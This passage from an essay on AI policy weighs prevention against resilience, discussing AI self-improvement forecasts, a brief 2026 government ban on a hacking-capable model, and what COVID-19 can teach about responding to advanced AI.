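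Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would start work on prevention and resilience at the same time. They want Congress to require safety tests for the most capable AI models and DNA screening for all customers, but they expect some threats to get through anyway. In their view, resilience is also a form of prevention, because an attacker who expects a quick and effective response has less to gain. That expectation might discourage a hostile state, but it would do less to discourage someone who wanted only to cause some deaths, and it would not prevent an accident.

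In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) gives prevention a larger role. He admires the argument that AI is a normal technology and thinks it fits much of the evidence so far, but he asks what happens if it is wrong. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI systems will be improving themselves by 2028. If they are, new abilities might appear too suddenly for anyone to prepare. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, Thompson writes that he can understand a plan for the government to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

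Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson does not say where he would stop. A government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading might start by restricting one company's product and go on to ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers may work. Thompson's worry is still serious, because adaptation works worst when capabilities jump suddenly.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how the White House set up a voluntary review of new models in early June, banned access to Mythos worldwide less than two weeks later, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. A government can evidently restrict a model within days, but it may do so erratically if it has no settled standards.

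Leicht and Phillips-Robins also explain why the same order of priorities will not suit every threat. Software companies may have needed only a few weeks of private access to Mythos, whereas biological defences take far longer to build. It is therefore urgent to screen DNA orders and to start building defences against pathogens now. A brief delay followed by fast repairs looks sufficient for most cyberattacks.

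### How much one case can prove

The online forum post *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* generalises from the pandemic that crises usually end somewhere in the middle, so people should mostly ignore the best and worst outcomes when they predict how the arrival of advanced AI will go. A commenter objected that the middle outcome is reassuring only if most of the possible outcomes are survivable, and we cannot learn from the pandemic whether they are.

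One case should change our minds somewhat. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that societies usually handle new threats badly and that they usually cope. If a record like that of COVID-19 is twice as likely if the pessimistic view is true, this person should raise their confidence in that view from 50% to 67%. Coming close to certainty would take several more cases of the same kind.

Nearly 200 countries faced the same virus with different policies, so the pandemic is fairly good evidence about early testing, closed borders and late lockdowns. But they all faced a virus with broadly the same fatality rate, and none faced an attacker.

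The pandemic is also a biased sample for comparing prevention with resilience, since we study it only because prevention failed. We can't tell how often prevention works, because nobody can count the outbreaks that laboratory precautions and market closures have prevented.
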